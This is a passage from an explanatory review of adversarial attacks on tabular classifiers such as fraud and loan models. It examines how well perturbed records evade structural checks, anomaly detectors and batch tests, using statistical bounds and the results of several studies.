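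Changing a payment's time is more complicated, because it can move the payment into or out of the period that a total covers. Switching to a different card can reset the count of recent payments to one.

An attack on the finished table might instead raise the count of recent payments directly, say from 5 to 12. For the new count to be correct, seven other payments would have to fall within the last 24 hours, and moving them there would change other counts. Melo and colleagues point out that the altered table may not correspond to any possible set of payments. A fraudster also could not make this change, since the bank calculates the count from its own log. Measuring how well such a record is concealed is of little use for understanding real fraud, because the bank would never receive it.

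A bank can check calculated columns exactly by recalculating them from the log. Researchers with only a published table often can't, because each row contains the totals but not the payments behind them. Even Melo and colleagues estimated the effect of time changes on many columns, because exact recalculation was too slow, and dropped the columns they could not estimate well. Their estimates were adequate for training a more robust model, but an exact recalculation could expose them.

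### Scoring dependence without fixed rules

Most relationships between columns are looser than a formula. Itzhakev and colleagues give the example of a lender that usually approves applicants with a high credit score but looks at income and debt when the score is low. No combination of these values is impossible, so a check can only measure how unlikely a record is.

Zhou and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, do this with a structural causal model in *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*. Such a model is a diagram of arrows between columns, without loops, and an equation for each column:

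$$x_j = f_j(x_{PA_j}, z_j)$$

Here $x_{PA_j}$ stands for the values of the column's parents, meaning the columns with arrows pointing to it, and $z_j$ is random noise. Income might be a parent of loan amount, for example. The violation score of a record is its negative log-likelihood, which adds up how improbable each value is given its parents:

$$V(x) = \sum_{j} -\log p(x_j \mid x_{PA_j})$$

One of their artificial datasets, called Chain, has four columns. The first, $x_1$, is a random number between 0 and 2. The others follow from it:

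$$x_2 = 2x_1 + \text{noise},\quad x_3 = x_2 + 0.5x_1 + \text{noise},\quad x_4 = \tanh(x_3) + \text{noise}$$

The noise has a variance of 0.01, so it typically moves a value by about 0.1. If $x_1$ is 1, $x_2$ should be near 2 and $x_3$ near 2.5. Apart from a constant, a gap of $g$ between a value and its equation adds $g^2/0.02$ to the score, so a typical gap of 0.1 adds 0.5. Suppose an attack raises $x_2$ from 2 to 2.5 and changes nothing else. The new value is well within the column's normal range, but it is 0.5 above what its equation gives. With the new $x_2$, $x_3$ should be 3, but it is still 2.5. Each gap of 0.5 adds 12.5, so the change raises the score by 25.

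Nobody knows the equations for real tables, so Zhou and colleagues estimate both the arrows and the equations with neural networks. The score therefore measures agreement with a learned model. In their main experiments, a perturbed record passes if its score is no higher than the original's score plus the median score of the training data. An attack could therefore double the score of a record that starts at the median, and the record would still pass. A bank doesn't have the original, but it could flag records that score higher than 95 per cent of clean records.

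### Measuring the error exactly on artificial data

On artificial data, Zhou and colleagues can check records against the equations that generated the data. Their Structural Consistency Error measures how far, on average, a record's values are from those the equations give. They used it to compare their own attack, which is designed to preserve relationships between columns, with several others. One of these, CAPGD, is part of the attack in *TabularBench* and had no information about the equations.

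| Artificial data | Error for CAPGD | Error for the structure-preserving attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1.59 | 0.14 |
| Collider (two columns determine a third) | 2.28 | 0.11 |
| Confounder (one column influences two others) | 2.01 | 0.08 |
| Cyclic (the columns influence each other in a loop) | 2.15 | 0.64 |

Preserving the structure weakened the attack only slightly on Chain, where the classifier's accuracy was 13.9 per cent under this attack and 8.3 per cent under CAPGD. The error was highest on the Cyclic data, probably because a model without loops cannot fully represent this data.

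Zhou and colleagues give no error for clean records, but it can be estimated from the equations for Chain. Noise alone would produce an average error of about 0.06 if the measure uses unsquared deviations, or 0.008 if it squares them. The structure-preserving attack's error of 0.14 is more than twice the clean level either way, so the attack still disturbs the relationships between columns, though far less than CAPGD does. Selection may also lower this figure, because the attack keeps only records that pass its own violation test.

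The true equations are unavailable for real data, so Zhou and colleagues instead counted the records that broke at least one explicit rule. On the URL data, 4.1 per cent of the structure-preserving attack's records broke a rule, compared with 25.7 per cent of CAPGD's. On Lending Club loans the figures were 22.6 and 48.9 per cent, and on CTU they were 51.5 and 65.7 per cent.

The CTU result shows why a learned score cannot replace hard rules. In another experiment, 99.1 per cent of the structure-preserving attack's CTU records passed the learned model's test. The count of broken rules covers records before any final correction, so the two sets of records may differ, but the contrast is still large. The model that judged these records had also guided the attack, as with the attack scored by its own autoencoder.

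### Flag rates without a false positive rate

Zhou and colleagues also trained an isolation forest on clean records from each dataset and ran it on the successful perturbed records. On the URL data, the forest flagged 61.4 per cent of CAPGD's records and 19.4 per cent of the structure-preserving attack's. On CTU, the rates were 85.6 and 52.9 per cent.

The paper does not report the detector's false positive rate, so the 19.4 per cent could be several times the rate for clean records or no higher. The comparison between the two attacks is more informative because both were tested with the same detector, although they may have succeeded on different records.

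The missing baseline matters even more for CTU. One model's reported accuracy on unperturbed records is 95.3 per cent, the same as the share of malicious records that this type of model recognises in *TabularBench*. This suggests that Zhou and colleagues attacked only malicious traffic, which makes up 0.74 per cent of the data. An isolation forest might flag much of this rare traffic before any attack, so the 52.9 per cent could be partly due to the original records rather than the attack.

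The figure for CAPGD on CTU is also hard to reconcile with the paper's main results. Under the size limit used in the detector test, the attack lowered the accuracy of the five models by at most 0.2 percentage points. The test data contain only about 400 malicious records, so the attack succeeded on roughly one record per model, far too few to produce a rate of 85.6 per cent. The detector test may have included records that the main results exclude for failing the violation test. The URL comparison is more reliable because CAPGD succeeded on many records there.

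Even if an isolation forest flags few rows, the columns may not fit together, because it can miss contradictions like a job without a salary.

### Whether the arrows can be trusted

A common objection to such models is that observational data generally cannot reveal the direction of cause and effect. Suppose loan amount and term are correlated and follow a joint normal distribution. A model in which the amount influences the term can give every record exactly the same probability as one in which the term influences the amount, so no number of clean records would show which model is right.

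This may not matter for the violation score alone, because two models that give every record the same probability also give it the same score. Direction does matter when an evaluator asks which columns should have changed together. If the loan amount influences the term, increasing the amount should usually lengthen the term, but changing the term need not affect the amount. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier methods for ignoring this asymmetry, so their own argument depends on getting the directions right.

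They tested this problem by damaging the learned diagrams. On the Confounder data, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 16.7 per cent with the intact diagram and 29.5 per cent after they removed 40 per cent of the arrows. When they reversed arrows instead, accuracy stayed below 35 per cent. They conclude that the method does not need a flawless diagram.

This is true of the attack's ability to fool the classifier, but not of its ability to preserve the structure. When the diagram's arrows were reversed, the Structural Consistency Error on the Confounder data rose as high as 9.2, compared with 0.08 for the intact diagram and 2.01 for CAPGD, which uses no diagram. A badly wrong diagram can therefore preserve the structure less well than no diagram. On real data, the violation score might not reveal the mistake, because it would be calculated from the same wrong diagram.

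## What statistical similarity says about detection

### A limit for one record

If perturbed applications closely resemble clean ones, there is a limit to how many of them any detector can catch. Write $P$ for the distribution of clean records, $Q$ for the distribution of perturbed ones, and $A$ for the set of all records that a detector would flag. The false positive rate is the probability $P(A)$ that a clean record falls in this set, and the detection rate is the same probability $Q(A)$ for a perturbed record. The total variation distance $TV$ is the largest difference between the two distributions over all possible sets, so the difference for this particular set cannot exceed it:

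$$Q(A) - P(A) \le TV$$

The detection rate is therefore at most the false positive rate plus the total variation distance. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses the same inequality to study privacy. At a distance of 0.05 and a false positive rate of 5 per cent, no detector that uses only the record can catch more than 10 per cent of perturbed records. This limit applies to isolation forests, autoencoders and SHAP rules, since they all use only the record. If a lender has 10,000 applications and 100 are perturbed, such a detector would catch at most 10 of them and flag 495 clean ones, so at most about one alarm in 50 would be real.

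The distance can be small even when some perturbed records are easy to detect. Suppose 5 per cent of an attack's records list a salary but no job, a combination that never appears in clean records, and the rest look ordinary. The distance is 0.05, yet a simple rule catches that 5 per cent with no false alarms.

Another attack might produce no contradictions but raise the share of overdrawn accounts from 10 to 15 per cent. The distance is again 0.05, but flagging every overdrawn account catches 15 per cent of perturbed records at a false positive rate of 10 per cent. Flagging a random half of these accounts would lower the false positive rate to 5 per cent and catch 7.5 per cent of perturbed records. If one application in 100 is perturbed, an overdrawn account raises the probability of tampering only from 1 to 1.5 per cent.

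The limit also depends on which clean records are used as the reference. If a model approves 60 per cent of clean applications and all the successful perturbed ones, the distance between the perturbed records and all clean data is at least 0.4, even if the perturbed records look exactly like clean approved ones. A detector could exploit this difference only by flagging approvals in general. This is a further reason to compare perturbed records with clean ones of the predicted class.

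*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, points out that earlier work applied the inequality to two single, known distributions. Clean data often mixes several groups. If a tenth of applicants are self-employed, and a detector flags 32 per cent of them but only 2 per cent of everyone else, its overall false positive rate is 5 per cent.

### What a batch adds

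A single overdrawn account is weak evidence of an attack, but the number of overdrawn accounts in a batch of 1,000 applications can be strong evidence. A clean batch of that size should contain about 100, with a standard deviation of 9.5. If every row is perturbed, the batch will contain about 150, which is more than five standard deviations above the expected number. An alarm that goes off in 5 per cent of clean batches would detect this attack more than 99 per cent of the time.

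For independent records, the distance $TV_n$ between batches of $n$ records is limited by

$$TV_n \le 1-(1-TV)^n$$

If the distance per record is 0.05, the distance between batches of 59 records can reach 0.95. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.05 between batches of 1,000 records, the distance per record would have to be no more than about 0.00005.

The attack that produces contradictions reaches this limit exactly, while the one that changes the share of overdrawn accounts stays well below it. The table assumes a false positive rate of 5 per cent for the overdrawn-account alarm; the contradiction rule produces no false positives.

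| | Salary without a job in 5% of perturbed rows | Overdrawn accounts up from 10% to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per record | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rows needed for a 95% chance of detection, all perturbed | 59 | about 470 |
| Chance of detection in 1,000 rows, 2% perturbed | 64% | about 6% |

When 2 per cent of rows are perturbed, the expected number of overdrawn accounts rises from 100 to 101, which is too small a change to notice. A single contradiction, however, is noticeable in a batch of any size.

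The distance for one record therefore does not determine how easily an observer can detect a batch. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026) give a formula, accurate up to constant factors, for the distance between batches in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*. They note that when detection is weak, even the squared Hellinger distance, a common alternative to total variation, does not determine how many records the observer needs.

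These calculations assume independent rows. If many applications come through the same broker, the number of overdrawn accounts varies more between clean batches, so an excess of 50 is less unusual. In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) point out that detectors for batches get a stronger signal than detectors for single records, but assume that a batch is either all clean or all perturbed, which makes them less practical.

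### Why passing a test rarely proves concealment

An evaluator can use the limit as a guarantee only if they know that the true distance is small, and tests usually can't establish this. A detector with a detection rate of 30 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent shows that the distance is at least 0.25, but a better detector might raise this lower bound to 0.8. Similarly, a classifier that separates an even mix of clean and perturbed records with 55 per cent accuracy shows a distance of at least 0.10. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) covers bounds of this kind.

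Testing only some of the columns can also give a lower estimate of the distance between two distributions, because the distance on part of a record never exceeds the distance on the whole record. *A Rate-Distortion Based Secrecy System with Side Information at the Decoders* (2014), a paper on secret communication, lists this property.

Suppose each application has a ten-digit reference number whose last digit is calculated from the other nine by a formula, and an attack replaces the number with random digits. Each digit is evenly spread in both the clean and the perturbed data. With 1,000 rows in each sample, a general test that doesn't use the formula has almost no chance of finding a difference. Yet the true distance between the distributions is 0.9, because only one random number in ten satisfies the formula. Anyone who knows the formula can therefore catch nine in ten perturbed records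 with no false alarms.

The exception is a comparison with few possible outcomes and many rows, such as one column of categories. In that case, an equivalence test can put an upper limit on the distance between the distributions, but the limit applies only to observers who see just the data being compared.

### Two verdicts on the same attack

The attack by He and colleagues that alters a record's code in an autoencoder shows how much two measures can disagree. On the phishing data, their own measure classed 17.8 per cent of the perturbed records as outliers when the target was an ordinary neural network, 8.1 per cent for a soft decision tree and 16.9 per cent for TabTransformer. When Zhou and colleagues ran the attack on phishing data from the same source, their isolation forest flagged 48.1 per cent. The experiments differed in several ways:

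| | He and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | 86 | 63 |
| Models attacked | three, reported separately | five, including TabTransformer, results pooled |
| Measure | Mahalanobis distance of the changed code, in the attack's own autoencoder | isolation forest trained on clean records |
| Intended false positive rate | 5% | not given |
| Limits on the change | a penalty for large changes to the code | a maximum $\ell_2$ norm of 0.5 and a maximum rise in the violation score |

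Both sets of figures appear to cover only successful attacks.

The results need not contradict each other, because each gives only a minimum distance. If the measure used by He and colleagues had its intended false positive rate, the 17.8 per cent implies a distance of at least about 0.13. If the isolation forest also flagged 5 per cent of comparable clean records, its result implies a distance of at least 0.43, and this higher minimum would be more informative. But if the forest flagged 40 per cent of clean phishing records, its result would imply a minimum distance of only 0.08.

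Comparing attacks under the same detector partly avoids this problem. He and colleagues classed all of the phishing records from PGD, an attack on the columns, as outliers, so their own autoencoder attack looked far better concealed. The isolation forest flagged 70.2 per cent of the records from PGD and 48.1 per cent of those from the autoencoder attack, a much smaller gap. On the Lending Club loans and the intensive-care records, it flagged slightly more records from the autoencoder attack than from PGD. However, Zhou and colleagues were promoting a rival attack and ran the autoencoder attack with its default settings, which may not suit those datasets.

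Explicit rules give a clearer result. Zhou and colleagues found that 38.2 per cent of the autoencoder attack's phishing records broke at least one rule for web addresses. If no clean record breaks these rules, the distance between the clean and adversarial distributions is at least 0.38, and the missing false positive rate doesn't matter. This figure covers records before any correction of invalid values, so it may not apply to the records a defender would receive.

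Detectors can disagree about the same records. In an experiment by Itzhakev and colleagues, an isolation forest caught all of the boundary attack's Twitter records, while an autoencoder caught only half. An evaluator who had run only the autoencoder would have badly underestimated the distance between the distributions. An attacker can also tailor records to pass a known test, as Kaya and colleagues demonstrated on images, so passing a published test is weaker evidence of concealment than passing one that the attack's designer did not know.

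### Detecting every possible change

A detector that catches one attack's records may miss those of another. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) considers what it would take to withstand every change up to a given size $\epsilon$. A robust detector classifies a clean record correctly and, for every version altered by at most $\epsilon$, either rejects it or gives the correct class. A robust classifier cannot reject records, so it must always give the correct class. Researchers had generally thought detection was the easier task.

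Tramèr proves that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size $\epsilon$ can build a classifier robust to changes of size $\epsilon/2$. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the record, and return its class if it does not reject the record.
2. If it does reject the record, search all records within $\epsilon/2$ for one that the detector accepts.
3. Return the class that the detector gives to the accepted record.

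Suppose a detector withstands any change of up to 1,000 marks to the loan amount. An applicant's true amount is 3,000 marks, and an attack raises it to 3,400. If the detector rejects the altered record, the classifier searches amounts from 2,900 to 3,900. It will find an accepted one, because the original 3,000 is in this range. Any other accepted amount in the range is at most 900 marks from the original, so the detector must classify it correctly too.

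The proof requires the distance to be a true metric, meaning that it is the same in both directions and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. A measure of the attacker's effort may fail this condition, since a change can be easy to make and hard to reverse. The detector must also withstand the worst possible change, not only the output of particular attacks, and the classifier's search may take an impractical amount of computing time. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out robust detection, but it means that claims of robust detection deserve as much scepticism as claims of robust classification. Tramèr argues that extra computing time is unlikely to make robust classification much easier, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does.

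Tramèr applied this reasoning to 14 published detectors for images. One of them misclassified 5 per cent of clean images, missed up to 19 per cent of attacks and had a false positive rate of up to 20 per cent. Even if these errors never overlap, they affect at most 44 per cent of images, so the detector should withstand attacks on at least 56 per cent. That would imply a classifier with 56 per cent accuracy against attacks half as large, compared with 10 per cent for the best classifier known at the time. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any then known. One was the 2017 detector by Grosse and colleagues, although its implied accuracy on handwritten digits was only slightly above the best known, at 98 against 94 per cent. Tramèr attributes these results mainly to the fact that most of the studies tested only fixed attacks. Other researchers later broke many of the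 detectors with stronger attacks.

For tables, the factor of two can matter a great deal. Suppose the distance is the number of altered columns. A detector that catches every one-column change then implies only a classifier that withstands changes to half a column, which means no changes at all. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that detecting a single altered field is hard. Tramèr draws a parallel with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Similarly, the last digit of the reference number can reveal that a digit is wrong but not which one, and the rule linking a loan's instalment to its amount, interest rate and term can reveal an error without showing which value is wrong.

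Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be used as a detector at $\epsilon$, but the proof needs a point halfway between the original and the altered record. Numerical columns usually have such a point, but a payment card column has no value halfway between Visa and MasterCard. A good classifier for tables with many categories therefore does not necessarily give a good detector.

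### Whether the changed record keeps its true class

These definitions assume that an altered record still belongs to its original class, which may be false if the change is large. Tramèr gives the example of a detector for handwritten digits that was tested against changes with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 8.9, which is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attack of this size could replace one digit with another, and a model that classified it as the new digit would be right.

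By convention, researchers working on tables usually keep a record's original label after changing the record. He et al., for instance, count an attack as successful whenever the model's prediction for the changed record differs from the original label, however much has changed. In the German Credit example from the beginning, the attack nearly doubled the amount the applicant asked for, and the model then predicted a default, which might be correct for a loan of that size.

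It also matters whether the applicant's circumstances changed or only the record did. Itzhakev and colleagues describe an applicant who slightly raises their reported income to get a loan approved. If the applicant really earns more, the chance of repayment may have risen, and the model may be right to approve the loan. If the applicant lied, the risk is unchanged. The row is identical in both cases, so no test on the rows can tell them apart.

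A false loan application that looks the same as honest ones does not necessarily reveal a flaw in the model. If 95 per cent of honest applicants with the same values repay, approval is sensible given the information the model has. Training the model to reject such records would make it reject honest applicants as well, so the remedy is to check the applicant's income.

True outcomes can later reveal perturbations that can't be detected from the rows alone. Suppose a model is wrong about 5 per cent of clean applications and, by definition, about every successfully perturbed one. Once the true outcomes are known, the distance between clean and perturbed cases is at least 0.95, even if the rows match perfectly. But a lender may wait months or years for a default, and by then it has already lost the money.

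*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) summarizes a study of TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, that reaches the same conclusion about changes in data generally. If the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes but the distribution of the inputs does not, a detector cannot find the change from the inputs alone.

### Evidence outside the record

The limit on detection depends on what the detector can see. Adding a query log, an earlier application or a pay slip is like adding columns to the record, so it can increase the distance between clean and perturbed cases but never reduce it. A distance of 0.05 for the row alone therefore does not limit how well an observer who also has such evidence can detect the change.

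Query logs and anomaly detectors expose different attacks. Itzhakev and colleagues report that on the Twitter data, the boundary attack needed about 300 queries per record, while HopSkipJump needed about 120,000. The isolation forest caught HopSkipJump's records less often, but HopSkipJump would have been much more conspicuous in the log. If every query required a loan application, even 300 would attract attention.

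The number of queries depends on the data as well as the attack. On the video data, the boundary attack needed about 59,000 queries per record. A query log does little to detect transferred attacks, which query the real model only once.

Earlier versions of a record can reveal changes that look ordinary on their own. The German Credit applicant's age fell from 64 to 58.6, and both ages are common among borrowers, but a bank with last year's application on file would see that the customer had grown younger. Other differences are weaker evidence, since people move house, change jobs and get pay rises. To judge changes in these columns, the bank would need to know how often honest customers' details change between applications. The bank can't make this comparison for new customers, because they have no earlier record.

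Some values can be checked at their source. Zhou and colleagues mention that the phishing data includes columns from external services, such as whether Google lists a web address and whether the internet's directory of site names contains it. A defender can look these values up again instead of trusting the ones in the record. The lender controls 19 columns in the Lending Club data, so the experiment did not let attacks change them.

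If a check with employers exposes 60 per cent of false incomes and wrongly queries 2 per cent of honest ones, the distance is at least 0.58 for an attack that relies on false incomes, even if the rows show no sign of the attack. But the check has costs, and people can miss visible evidence, as the reviewers of edited loan documents often did.

### When clean data changes by itself

Data also changes without an attack. In a recession, the share of applicants with an overdrawn account might rise from 10 to 15 per cent. A batch of 1,000 honest applications would then contain about 150 such accounts, the same number that the attack produced in the earlier example. A test against last year's data would raise the same alarm in both cases. The alarm would correctly indicate that the distribution had changed, but it couldn't show whether tampering was the cause. Kaya and colleagues note that researchers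 use the same kind of two-sample test to look for natural shifts in data.

Detectors for single records have this problem too. Suppose a bank's scores follow a bell curve, and it sets its threshold so that 5 per cent of last year's clean applications score above it. If economic conditions then raise all scores by half a standard deviation, the false positive rate rises from 5 to 12.6 per cent. Among 9,900 clean applications, false alarms would rise from 495 to about 1,250.

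One experiment on images suggests that a detector can sometimes tolerate natural change and still detect attacks. *USAD* compared batches of 50 CIFAR-10 photographs altered by PGD with batches of 50 clean photographs from CIFAR-10.1, a separate set that represented a harmless shift. With the threshold set so that 1 per cent of the harmless batches raised an alarm, its two test statistics detected 99.57 and 99.93 per cent of the attacked batches.

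This is encouraging, but the conditions favoured detection. The natural shift was small, every image in an attacked batch was perturbed, and the threshold relied on examples of that shift. A bank can use past years to see how much its clean data normally varies, but the next recession may look different. A threshold loose enough to allow for a recession would also let through an attack that changes the data by a similar amount.

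For a single column, the bank can partly separate the two effects. Suppose the loan amounts in a set of known perturbed records are at a total variation distance of 0.30 from last year's clean data, and this year's clean data is at a distance of 0.05 from last year's. The perturbed records must then be at least 0.25 from this year's clean data, because 0.30 cannot exceed the sum of that distance and 0.05. Natural change between the two years cannot explain this remaining distance. The calculation requires records from this year that the bank knows to be clean, for example because it has verified them independently.
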